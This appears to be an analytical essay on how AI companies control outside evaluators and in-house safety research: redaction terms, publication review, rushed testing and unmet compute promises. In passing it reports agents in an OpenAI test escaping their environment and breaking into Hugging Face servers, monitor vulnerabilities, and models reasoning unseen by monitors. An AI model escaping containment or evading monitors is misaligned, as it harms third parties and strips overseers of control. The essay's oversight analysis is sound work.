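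OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published account except the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report, and removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they had marked the removal.

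They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They wrote that they were aware a harsh account might deter companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their findings, but these changes are more worrying than the redactions, which are marked, because readers can't tell whether a sentence has been softened. A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for insisting on restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted outsiders to have the access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes in the United States, and wanted the law to require this after severe incidents.

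### From the September promises to the October terms

In September 2026 both companies promised more than the inquiry had been given. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access, and OpenAI later endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. More than 200 researchers signed a letter setting out evaluators' minimum conditions, including protection from retaliation. At the end of the month, leading AI companies signed a one-page White House accord that calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how to carry it out.

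However, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, according to two people familiar with the negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, according to one of Reuters' sources, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

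A week later Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. It gives six METR employees roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and the company encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may dispute these redactions in public without revealing the redacted material. METR has the highest of three planned tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but similar publication rights, and those in the lowest need permission to publish.

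OpenAI's pilot was narrower. One METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for spotting misbehaving agents, and METR wrote in its 22 October summary that they discovered "a number of novel vulnerabilities". According to The Wall Street Journal, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. Some secrecy makes sense, since a model that read the full report could use it to evade detection. METR had run a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March.

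### OpenAI's November agreements

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some behaviour. A second METR assessment depends on further talks. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, which thezvi compares to contract work.

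Apollo's publication terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not redact material merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. Transluce can't tell the public about its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

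Critics said this fell short of Altman's pledge. thezvi points out that the assessors have no access to OpenAI's Slack, and that none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety policies. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve research team members and choose which staff they may speak to. OpenAI replied that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluation, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The source for this reply is Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a weak source that relays an NPR report. The critics are right about the pledge, because an ordinary employee doesn't need a manager's permission to ask a colleague what went wrong.

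| | Hugging Face inquiry, July–August | Anthropic and METR, October | OpenAI monitoring pilot, October | OpenAI's four assessors, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | OpenAI agreed to METR, which hired Greenblatt | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who pays | METR took no fee; OpenAI gave about $400,000 in credits | METR takes no fee; Anthropic supplies equipment and offices | METR takes no fee | METR takes no fee; OpenAI supplies Apollo and Transluce with tools and computing power |
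| What is excluded | The main model's training, safeguards, events outside the set dates | Customer data, legally privileged material, architecture | Everything except the monitoring system | Slack, unapproved staff, and, for Apollo, material withheld for security or trade secrecy |
| Who may publish | The investigators, after OpenAI's redactions | METR, which may dispute redactions publicly | METR, after OpenAI's redactions | Depends on the assessor |
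| Who can end it | OpenAI, which invited each visit | Anthropic or METR | It ended after three weeks | Apollo's and Transluce's terms run out; OpenAI decides whether to renew |

The entries on ending rest partly on inference. No law obliges either company to keep an evaluator, so a company that dislikes the results can let an agreement lapse and choose someone else. For METR, at least, losing access is probably a bigger worry than losing money. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no compensation for this kind of work, though companies give it access and computing credits, and it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Anthropic's conditions also bar evaluators from holding its shares or taking its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. But METR can't do this work without access,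 which only the companies can give. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

### When the danger is in the excluded design

Supporters of embedding outside evaluators hope that it will make companies accountable. This would be hardest to achieve when a danger comes from the model's architecture, which Anthropic's agreement excludes. For example, a company might adopt a design like the one reported for OpenAI's Astra, which improves performance but leaves less of the model's reasoning in writing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the September report about Astra "confused", but said that he too was concerned about a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

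METR's staff at Anthropic could probably detect the effect by testing whether the new model can solve, without writing anything, problems that its predecessor solved only with pages of written reasoning. Nothing in the agreement stops them from publishing that result. But the exclusion would make it much harder to find the cause, because evaluators who can't see the design would have to take Anthropic's word for it. The cause matters because Anthropic might be able to reverse the effect if training had taught the model to write less, but the problem may get worse with each larger version if the architecture lets the model reason without writing.

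The evaluator would also find out late, because there is nothing to test until the company has trained a model. Employees can object while the design is still a proposal. Mikita Balesni and others at OpenAI did this in August when they argued that companies should agree not to build models whose written reasoning people can't read. An Anthropic employee with the same concern may tell METR about almost anything except the design that causes it. So the earliest warning still has to come from staff, through the company's own channels.

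OpenAI's agreement with Apollo comes closer to addressing this problem. Apollo will test four claims, including that the reasoning behind subversion (a model covertly working against its developer) "would be detectable". But Mother Jones reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property. If that information concerned the design, Apollo could say that it had been unable to settle the question, and the public would at least know that the question was open.

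The companies have good reason to fear that evaluators, like staff, could take a design to a rival. METR works with several competing companies, and it disclosed two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key for public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Reuters reported that the talks had covered a rule against embedding evaluators at two companies at once. That would reduce the risk of leaks, but it would also stop the same people from comparing companies firsthand. The risk of leaks doesn't justify removing a finding that is merely embarrassing.

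METR asked for more in October, proposing that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. Less access might be enough in this case, since an evaluator doesn't need the full design to find out how much computation a model can do in sequence before it has to write something down. The company could formally confirm that figure, and a trusted person could check it on the company's premises. Even this figure may be hard to get, since OpenAI treated some figures about the length of its agents' transcripts as intellectual property.

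If METR did publish a warning about such a design, Anthropic could still go on training the model. The agreement lets METR speak but gives it no power to stop anything, so the warning would have an effect only if Anthropic's leaders, its customers or a government acted on it.

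## Management control over what safety research reports

METR can publish findings that Anthropic would rather keep quiet, but a researcher employed by an AI company usually needs the company's permission to publish. The company gives or refuses permission through publication review, in which it checks research results before they can be released.

Reviewers look for many problems besides damage to the company's image. A paper on how to defeat a safety filter may contain a working attack, and engineers need time to fix the filter before criminals read the paper. A paper on what a model has memorised may reproduce someone's phone number. Reviewers also catch errors and stop authors from revealing training methods that a rival could copy.

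Protecting the company's reputation is a separate aim, but a reviewer can easily disguise it as one of the others. One test is whether the reviewer would have wanted the same change to a flattering result. A lawyer who strikes a customer's name from a study of failures should also strike it from a study of successes. Another test, as with limits on access, is when the restriction ends. A delay that gives engineers time to fix a flaw should end once the flaw is fixed, but one meant to spare the company embarrassment can last as long as the result is embarrassing.

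### Choosing the question

Management can influence a study most easily before it starts, when there is no result to suppress. In 2020 Google introduced a "sensitive topics" review, according to Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). The company asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before they pursued topics such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race, gender or political affiliation. The dozens of listed topics also included China, the oil industry and bias in Google's own services. An internal web page cited ethical, "reputational", regulatory and legal issues as reasons for the policy.

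Before a study has results, a lawyer can usefully warn that collecting photographs of faces may break privacy law. Public relations staff seem to have little to add at this stage beyond a guess at whether the company will like the results. Still, Google did not forbid these topics. Jeff Dean, who headed its research, said its scientists had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year.

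Former Meta employees describe much tighter control. They studied users' safety on social media and in virtual reality, so their case is only a parallel to AI safety work, but their account of how a company can steer its own researchers is unusually detailed. Sattizahn (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* that Meta tightened its rules after Frances Haugen, another employee, disclosed in 2021 how its products affected teenagers' mental health. He said that researchers in sensitive areas needed a lawyer's approval at every stage, and that Meta controlled their topics, questions and methods. A letter to Meta from Senator Blackburn's office cites guidance barring researchers from asking teenagers questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image.

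Meta's spokeswoman, Dani Lever, said the accusers had "stitched together" a few examples to fit a false narrative, and that the company had no blanket ban on research about children under 13. Cayce Savage, who led Meta's research on youth safety in virtual reality, called the company's response untruthful in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025). Sattizahn (2025) said in written answers to senators that six current and former researchers had made sworn declarations and handed over thousands of pages of documents.

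This evidence is much stronger than one aggrieved person's recollection, although the accusers chose the documents. Lever's denial doesn't refute the main allegation, because a company can bar particular questions without imposing a blanket ban. The guidance about dieting is the least damning part, because a survey question about dieting could upset a fourteen-year-old, and a careful researcher might leave it out without a lawyer's prompting.

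The complaint about OpenAI's economic research is harder to assess because there is less public evidence. The economist Tom Cunningham left the company in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relays a WIRED report, he had grown frustrated with limits on publishing certain kinds of work. His farewell message described a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. At least one other team member had also left. Cunningham now works on evaluation methods at METR.

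*The “How” and “Why”*, a later piece by OpenAI's economists, explains how they choose their work. It lists layoffs among their subjects and says their role is to "measure and inform, but not overclaim". It doesn't explain who must approve a finding before publication, which was the subject of Cunningham's complaint.

In April 2026 the team did publish on the threat to jobs. OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* considers what AI can do in an occupation, how much the work still needs people, how demand responds when costs fall, and how much workers already use AI. The economists put 18% of US jobs at "relatively higher risk" in the near term. Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* presented this as "just 18%", though the same figure could be described as "nearly one job in five". Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom*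 (2026) added that AI could in theory handle 90% of the tasks in the highest-risk occupations, while workers there used it for less than a quarter of that.

The company released these unwelcome figures about jobs, so it was not trying to hide every such figure. But Cunningham objected to limits on what the team could publish, and outsiders cannot test that claim by reading only the published work. They would need a list of the studies that the economists proposed and management turned down.

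### Data, access and design

An employer can also allow a study but control its data. Sattizahn said that his research in Germany found adults or other users demanding sex acts and nude photos from children in Meta's virtual reality, and that Meta told him to erase the evidence. He also accused the company of having recordings and notes destroyed, and of using outside contractors to hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them.

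AI safety researchers depend on their employer for access to the model as well as the data. If management gives them only the version that customers get, they can truthfully report that it gave no dangerous help, and readers may think the model was unable to help when it had refused to.

In Sattizahn's first studies of virtual reality at Meta, 44% of users reported some harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. Among women, 47% said that harm had caused them anxiety or stress, compared with 23% of men. He said that Meta then removed the questions about psychological and emotional harm because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. Anyone comparing later surveys with earlier ones would see no more reports of anxiety and might conclude that the headsets had become safer.

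He said Meta also told him to describe the harm as an industry-wide problem and not to write reports that tied it to Meta. Such a report could be accurate about the industry, but it would leave out information parents need to choose between headsets and give Meta's engineers less reason to fix the company's own headset.

### Changing the words

Reviewers can change how a paper describes its results without changing the results themselves. Reuters reported that reviewers of three Google papers from 2020 had asked the authors not to cast the company's technology in a negative light. Google declined to comment on that report.

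The clearest change was in a paper on software that recommends videos and other content. A draft raised concerns that such systems could promote "disinformation, discriminatory or otherwise unfair results". The published version said instead that they could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". A senior manager had told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from "the real challenges". The authors also removed every reference to Google products, including YouTube. A reader of the final paper would not guess what had worried its authors, though nothing in the correspondence Reuters described shows that the manager dictated the new sentence.

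In a paper on understanding foreign languages, the authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after reviewers asked them to, according to one source. They write in one part of the published text that they used Google Translate and in another that they had to "review and fix inaccurate translations", so an attentive reader can infer that Google Translate made mistakes.

The remaining paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. One of its authors, Nicholas Carlini, later emailed hundreds of colleagues about the lawyers' edits, which he called "deeply insidious". Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) lists some of the changes. "Concerns" became "considerations" and "dangers" became "risks". The lawyers also required the authors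 to delete references to Google's technology, the finding that AI had leaked copyrighted content, and the words "breach" and "sensitive".

Google replied that it had no objection to the subject and had edited the paper thoroughly because the authors had used some legal terms inaccurately. This is plausible for "breach", which has a legal meaning, since a company's own paper could become evidence in a lawsuit. It doesn't explain changing "concerns" to "considerations", because a lawyer who makes that change replaces a scientist's judgement about how much something matters with a vaguer one.

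Three papers are a small fraction of the 200 or more that Dean counted, but they are only the ones that somebody told a reporter about. When researchers abandon a study after a discouraging meeting, there is no pair of drafts to compare. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that, according to one Google employee with experience of the review process, resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. If so, papers about the products that earned the most money were the most likely to meet resistance.

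### Blocking or delaying release

The best-known dispute over whether a paper could appear at all concerns *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which discusses the risks of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Its authors included Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who jointly led Google's ethical AI team, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. The paper reviewed earlier work on the models' energy use, on racist and sexist language in the training text, and on how easily people could use the models to mislead others. It reported no new experiments. In November 2020 a Google executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its Google authors' names.

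Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces both sides' emails. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for reviewers' comments. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before the authors wrote the paper, and in two months had heard from them only requests for updates. More than thirty researchers had received the draft for comment. Dean knew of the draft by October, and according to Simonite he told Gebru that he would learn from reading it.

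Dean also objected on scientific grounds that the paper ignored later research on making models more efficient and less biased. Reuters heard a recording of a February 2021 staff meeting at which he called it problematic to cite environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring better figures. Gebru defended the citation. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found that the draft had 128 references and mentioned several efforts to shrink models and measure their bias. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company's reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

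If Dean was right about the figure, he had good reason to demand a correction, which authors can usually make in an afternoon. But Kacholia gave Gebru's manager a document of criticisms to read aloud to Gebru, with instructions not to send it, and nobody would say who had written it. Google later said managers feared Gebru would circulate the feedback inside the company. According to Gebru, the document described the paper as too bleak and Google's own uses of language models as "engineered to avoid" the problems the paper raised. Those criticisms sound like a defence of a product. The concern for accuracy may also have been sincere, but an anonymous review with no chance to revise gave the authors no way to address it.

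The dispute ended Gebru's employment at Google. She says she was fired, while Google says she resigned. The paper was still published in 2021, without Google's affiliation. Bender had tenure and did not work for Google, so the company could not remove her name.

Dean conceded that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing", and Google promised clearer rules and a questionnaire to sort risky projects from ordinary ones. Simonite reports that under the later guidance, lawyers and product teams became more involved in projects on sensitive or commercial topics. Researchers would at least know what to expect, but people with an interest in the product had gained influence.

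By 2025 competition had become a stronger reason for secrecy. That April, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made its publication review stricter. The newspaper relied on seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the new rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI and made it harder to publish commercially valuable techniques or work that could expose weaknesses in products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research.

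Withholding a technique that improves models is ordinary commercial prudence, but withholding research on a model's weaknesses deprives the people who rely on it of a warning. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says that the company held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models, and also research on weaknesses in OpenAI's. Vanity alone doesn't explain withholding the OpenAI research. Perhaps managers wanted to avoid a quarrel in which each company published the other's flaws, but in that case the public would lose both sets of findings.

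Carlini had left DeepMind a month earlier. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) he wrote that approval to publish had become much harder to get, and that he had published only by forcing papers through regardless of the rules. He thinks research on security flaws should be open by default. He declined to describe individual disputes, so outsiders can't judge whether DeepMind was justified in any of them. He moved to Anthropic, which he believed treated safety as something to share rather than a competitive advantage, though he admitted receiving assurances that others might not get.

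It is less clear that the rules drove many others away. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks technical staff, found that DeepMind's share of hiring for research and advanced engineering in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49% to 18.6% over the three years to 2025–26. Its researchers suggested that the publication rules may have contributed. The current and former staff Nolan interviewed talked about cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic.

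Timing matters for safety documents as well as for papers. In 2019, Mitchell, Gebru and their colleagues introduced model cards at Google, documents that describe how a company built and tested a model. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it did not publish a model card, although it had promised at an international summit to report its models' capabilities and risks publicly. A simplified six-page card followed three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

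### How honest studies add up to a false answer

A company can mislead the public by choosing which studies to release, even if it changes nothing in them. Suppose a model fails a safety test 5% of the time, and many teams at the company measure this rate properly and independently. If each team uses about 120 test prompts, chance will make their estimates vary around 5%, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Management then publishes only the estimates below 5%.

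For a bell-shaped distribution, the average of the lower half lies √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations below the centre. The average in print is therefore 5 − 0.8 × 2, or about 3.4%. Milder or stricter rules give other answers:

| What the company publishes | Share of studies that appear | Average failure rate in print |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 5.0% |
| All estimates below 5%, half of the others | 75% | 4.5% |
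| All estimates below 5%, a quarter of the others | 62.5% | 4.0% |
| Only estimates below 5% | 50% | 3.4% |
| Only estimates below 3% | 16% | 1.9% |

Running more studies under the same rule, even with a thousand teams, would leave the published average at 3.4%, and readers would trust it more because so many studies agreed. Larger studies would help because their estimates vary less. With 1,900 prompts each, the standard deviation falls to half a point and the published average rises to 4.6%.

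Management may bias what safety research reports without meaning to deceive anyone. If a reviewer approves favorable results but sends unfavorable ones back for another check, some of the unfavorable results will go unpublished because the check finds real mistakes. Favorable results with similar mistakes will still be published because they didn't get the extra check.

Delaying mainly bad results makes the published record look better than the full record while the delay lasts. Suppose that teams finish studies at a steady rate, and that the company publishes good results at once and bad ones after six months. For the first six months, the published average is 3.4%, compared with 5% for all the studies. After a year it is 4.5%, and it continues to rise towards 5%. By then the company may have replaced the model, and few people would still need the accurate figure. DeepMind's reported embargo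 applied to papers on strategic grounds, which may or may not coincide with bad news.

### What sponsorship does to medical research

Nobody has measured how far AI companies' findings depart from what independent researchers would have found, but medicine has better evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with different sources of funding. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. For harms, the estimate was too imprecise to show whether there was a difference.

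The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual quality checks, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors unaware of who gets which treatment. A reader who inspected them one at a time would have had little reason for suspicion. The explanation for their results must lie partly in things those checks miss, such as comparing a product with a weak rival treatment or releasing only some results. Part of it may also be innocent, since a manufacturer might pay mainly for trials of products it already has reason to think will work.

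The warning about quality checks applies to AI with little change. A safety evaluation can use a sensible method and sound statistics but still test the wrong version of the model, or be the only one of six evaluations with a flattering result. The 1.27 figure can't be applied to AI, because the incentives and working arrangements differ. Drug companies often pay researchers at universities, while AI companies employ theirs directly, which probably gives management more influence. But an AI company sometimes benefits from an alarming result, because it makes the model look impressive as well as dangerous. Bias in AI research could therefore exaggerate some dangers and hide others.

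### Registration, deadlines and a right to publish

Registering a study in advance means filing its question, method and planned measurements with someone outside the team before anyone knows the results. Readers can then count the studies that have not appeared. Suppose a register lists forty studies of the model above, and twenty have appeared, all with failure rates below 5%. A reader who suspects that the other twenty came out worse can estimate the median of all forty at close to 5%, which is correct. Without the register, the same reader would have estimated 3.4%.

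Registration would also have exposed some of what Sattizahn alleges, since people could have asked why a registered German study had no published findings. It would not have addressed the questions that Meta struck out before research began, or shown that Google's reviewers changed "dangers" to "risks". A public entry might reveal an unreleased model or point attackers to a weakness, so a sensible scheme would let an outside body keep the details confidential and publish only the number of studies registered, finished and released.

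Fixed review deadlines address delay, but the Stochastic Parrots dispute suggests that they need to bind both authors and reviewers. Google required authors to allow two weeks for review, and Dean said the paper's authors had not. If the rule had also required reviewers to send written comments within those two weeks, an author who followed it could not have received an unexplained order to withdraw long afterwards. Silence past the deadline would have to count as approval, or the company could still delay the paper by not responding. The deadline also has to be short. DeepMind's limit was fixed, but six months is a long time in the life of an AI model.

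In 2021 some founding editors of an AI ethics journal made a less demanding proposal, that industry researchers disclose who had vetted their work and how. If the memorisation paper had included a note that company lawyers had required changes, readers would have known to treat its mild language with caution. They still wouldn't have known what the stronger language was, unless the authors had also been able to deposit the earlier draft.

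A right to publish goes further because it removes management's veto. Staff could have terms like those METR obtained from Anthropic, under which redactions would be limited to such things as a working attack, personal data or a training method, and could be disputed publicly. Management could no longer block a paper for inaccuracy, but the company could publish a reply. This would have suited the argument over Stochastic Parrots, because Dean could have published his better energy figures and let readers compare them.

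Such a right would be worth less to an employee than to METR, because a staff researcher depends on the company for a salary and for the next project. A manager who can't block a paper can still deny its author computing power for the next one.

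## Deadlines, scarce resources and self-censorship

An employer's interests can weaken safety work without anyone banning research or telling employees to keep quiet. A manager might turn down a safety team's request for more computing power or set a launch date three weeks away. An employee who watched a colleague raise a concern and get nowhere may not raise the next one. Outsiders have little evidence of this afterwards, because there is seldom an order to find or an earlier draft to compare.

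### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

On 29 October 2026, Greg Casar of Texas and nineteen other Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about its security incidents and the dismissal of its safety researchers. By their account, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, two employees warned executives months before the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

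The lawmakers took this from The New York Times, so their letter is not independent evidence that the exchange happened. They also complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter. In an August letter, the Office of Rep. Casar had asked whether OpenAI ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. If OpenAI was answering that letter, the warnings were clearly relevant, but their omission doesn't confirm or disprove what the executives reportedly said.

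Whatever the executives said, the employees were right about the monitoring. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the models in the July tests ran without the systems that automatically review and block risky activity. In late October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The agents did much of the work of breaking in within 13 hours, so a person on duty would probably have had time to stop them. The replay overstates how well the new monitors work, because OpenAI improved them after studying this attack. Still, it suggests that the company could have built better monitoring with some engineering time.

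In their reported reply, the executives did not dispute that the monitoring was weak. They may have thought this acceptable because the models were supposed to be sealed off from the internet, which would have made monitoring a second line of defence. Their argument about shipping applies poorly to the main model in the attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it, but the employees may have been worried about other models.

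### Who has to prove what

OpenAI's own timeline includes a better-documented decision. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that on 27 June a security tool alerted the company to suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI has since conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

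A decision like this depends heavily on whether staff must prove danger or safety. Suppose that one such alert in ten means a real escape (an invented figure). If staff must show that a test is dangerous before stopping it, they will let it run, because the alert is probably harmless. On the same evidence, they will stop the test if they must show that it is safe before continuing, because a 10% chance of an escape is too high to call the test safe. Stopping does less expected harm whenever an escape would do more than ten times as much damage as an interrupted test, and breaking into another company's servers very likely would.

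A deadline can shift the burden of proof onto whoever wants to stop a test, even without a formal rule change. Stopping a test causes a visible delay, and the test usually turns out to have been safe to continue. After a few false alarms, staff may start to demand strong evidence of danger before they interrupt anything. The on-call staff in June may not have been thinking about a launch date and could simply have misread the alert. But a company that wants staff to require evidence of safety before continuing a test has to put that in writing and accept some late results.

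### Shorter tests

OpenAI has faced complaints about rushed testing since at least 2024. Press Herald (2024) relayed a Washington Post report that company leaders had hurried GPT-4o's safety tests to meet a May release date, despite employees' concerns about the schedule. The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* put the testing time at one week. OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch was "stressful for our teams".

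Both sides could be right, because a team can complete every test on its list in a week if someone chose only tests that would fit in that time. Outsiders would need to know which other tests the team would have run with more time.

Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* recounts a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time from months to days. OpenAI's spokesperson called its practices "really rigorous" and suggested that such descriptions weren't very fair. The company had just revised its Preparedness Framework. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, pointed out that the revision dropped a promise to test versions of its models fine-tuned to perform better in risky fields such as bioengineering. He was happy with the revision overall, but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

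Fine-tuning a model before testing it takes longer than just sending it questions, so a company in a hurry has a reason to drop fine-tuning tests first. Nobody has shown that OpenAI dropped them for that reason. It may have decided that the results weren't worth the work.

What a shorter test misses depends on how rare the problem is. Suppose that a failure shows up at random, on average once in every 30 days of testing. The chance of seeing it at least once in *t* days is 1 − e^(−t/30):

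| Length of test | Failure that appears once a day | Failure that appears once in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 63% | 3% |
| 7 days | 99.9% | 21% |
| 30 days | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 90 days | over 99.9% | 95% |

A week of testing is enough to find common failures, so a product team can reasonably feel that the tests went well. But it is usually too short to find rare failures, which customers will soon run into because they use the model far more than the testers did.

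Defenders of fast testing can argue that tests can run in parallel. Thirty copies of a test running for one day can find as many random failures as one copy running for thirty days. This works well for tests that can be run and graded automatically, but less well when a failure develops over a long session or a person has to read the transcript to work out what went wrong. Running thirty copies at once also takes thirty times as many chips that day, and safety teams have had trouble getting chips.

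Safety reports can also lag behind product releases. *Obsolete* notes that OpenAI released its research tool Deep Research weeks before the accompanying safety report, which described the tool as a frontier model. Customers deciding whether to trust the tool in those weeks had no safety report to consult. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, OpenAI had committed to publishing safety results when it launched frontier models. It released GPT-4.1 without a separate report and said the model was not a frontier model.

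### The case for deadlines

Safety researchers have particular reasons to want deadlines. A study of a model's weaknesses is most useful before the launch, when the company can still fix them. A deadline also forces a team to set priorities. Ten researchers with two weeks will probably start with the dangers they think most likely and most serious, but without a deadline they might spend a year perfecting a measurement that doesn't affect any decisions.

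This defence works only if a bad test result can delay the launch. If the launch will go ahead whatever the tests show, researchers have an incentive to look for problems they can fix in the time left. In May 2024 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that they weren't sure when future models would meet the company's safety bar, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). In August 2026 OpenAI did delay Astra over its abilities in cybersecurity. The delay is real evidence in the company's favour, because OpenAI gave something up by waiting. But it came after the attack on Hugging Face, when attorneys general and members of Congress were asking questions. The two employees had reportedly made their case months earlier, when OpenAI was under much less pressure to listen.

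### The promised 20% of computing power

Altman and Brockman were answering Jan Leike, who had just resigned. He and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had led the Superalignment team, whose task was to work out how to make AI safe once it is smarter than people. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years.

Alignment researchers need computing power because many of their experiments consist of training or running large models. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited people familiar with the team's work who said it never got the computing power OpenAI had promised. Quartz, citing the same report, wrote that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and that the team's allocation never came close to the promised 20%. OpenAI did not immediately respond to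 Quartz's request for comment.

Those sources were anonymous, but Leike made a similar complaint under his own name. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes him describing his team as "struggling for compute". He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had disagreed with the leadership about its priorities for quite some time before he reached a breaking point. In the part of their reply that Axios quoted, Altman and Brockman discussed raising safety work to match the stakes of each new model but did not address the shortage of compute.

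Leike led the team, so he knew how much it received, but he had also lost an argument over budgets. His complaint agrees with the anonymous accounts, but neither gives a figure for what the team got, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fell a little short or gave the team almost nothing.

The promise is also hard to check because its size depends on what the 20% is a share of. If a company promises a fifth of the chips it owns today and its stock of chips doubles every year, the promised chips will be 10% of the total after one year and 5% after two. If it promises a fifth of whatever it owns at the time, the share stays at 20% and the number of chips it must provide keeps growing. A four-year promise also lets the company deliver most of the chips near the end. OpenAI could have argued in 2024 that it still had time, but it closed the team that May, long before the four years were over.

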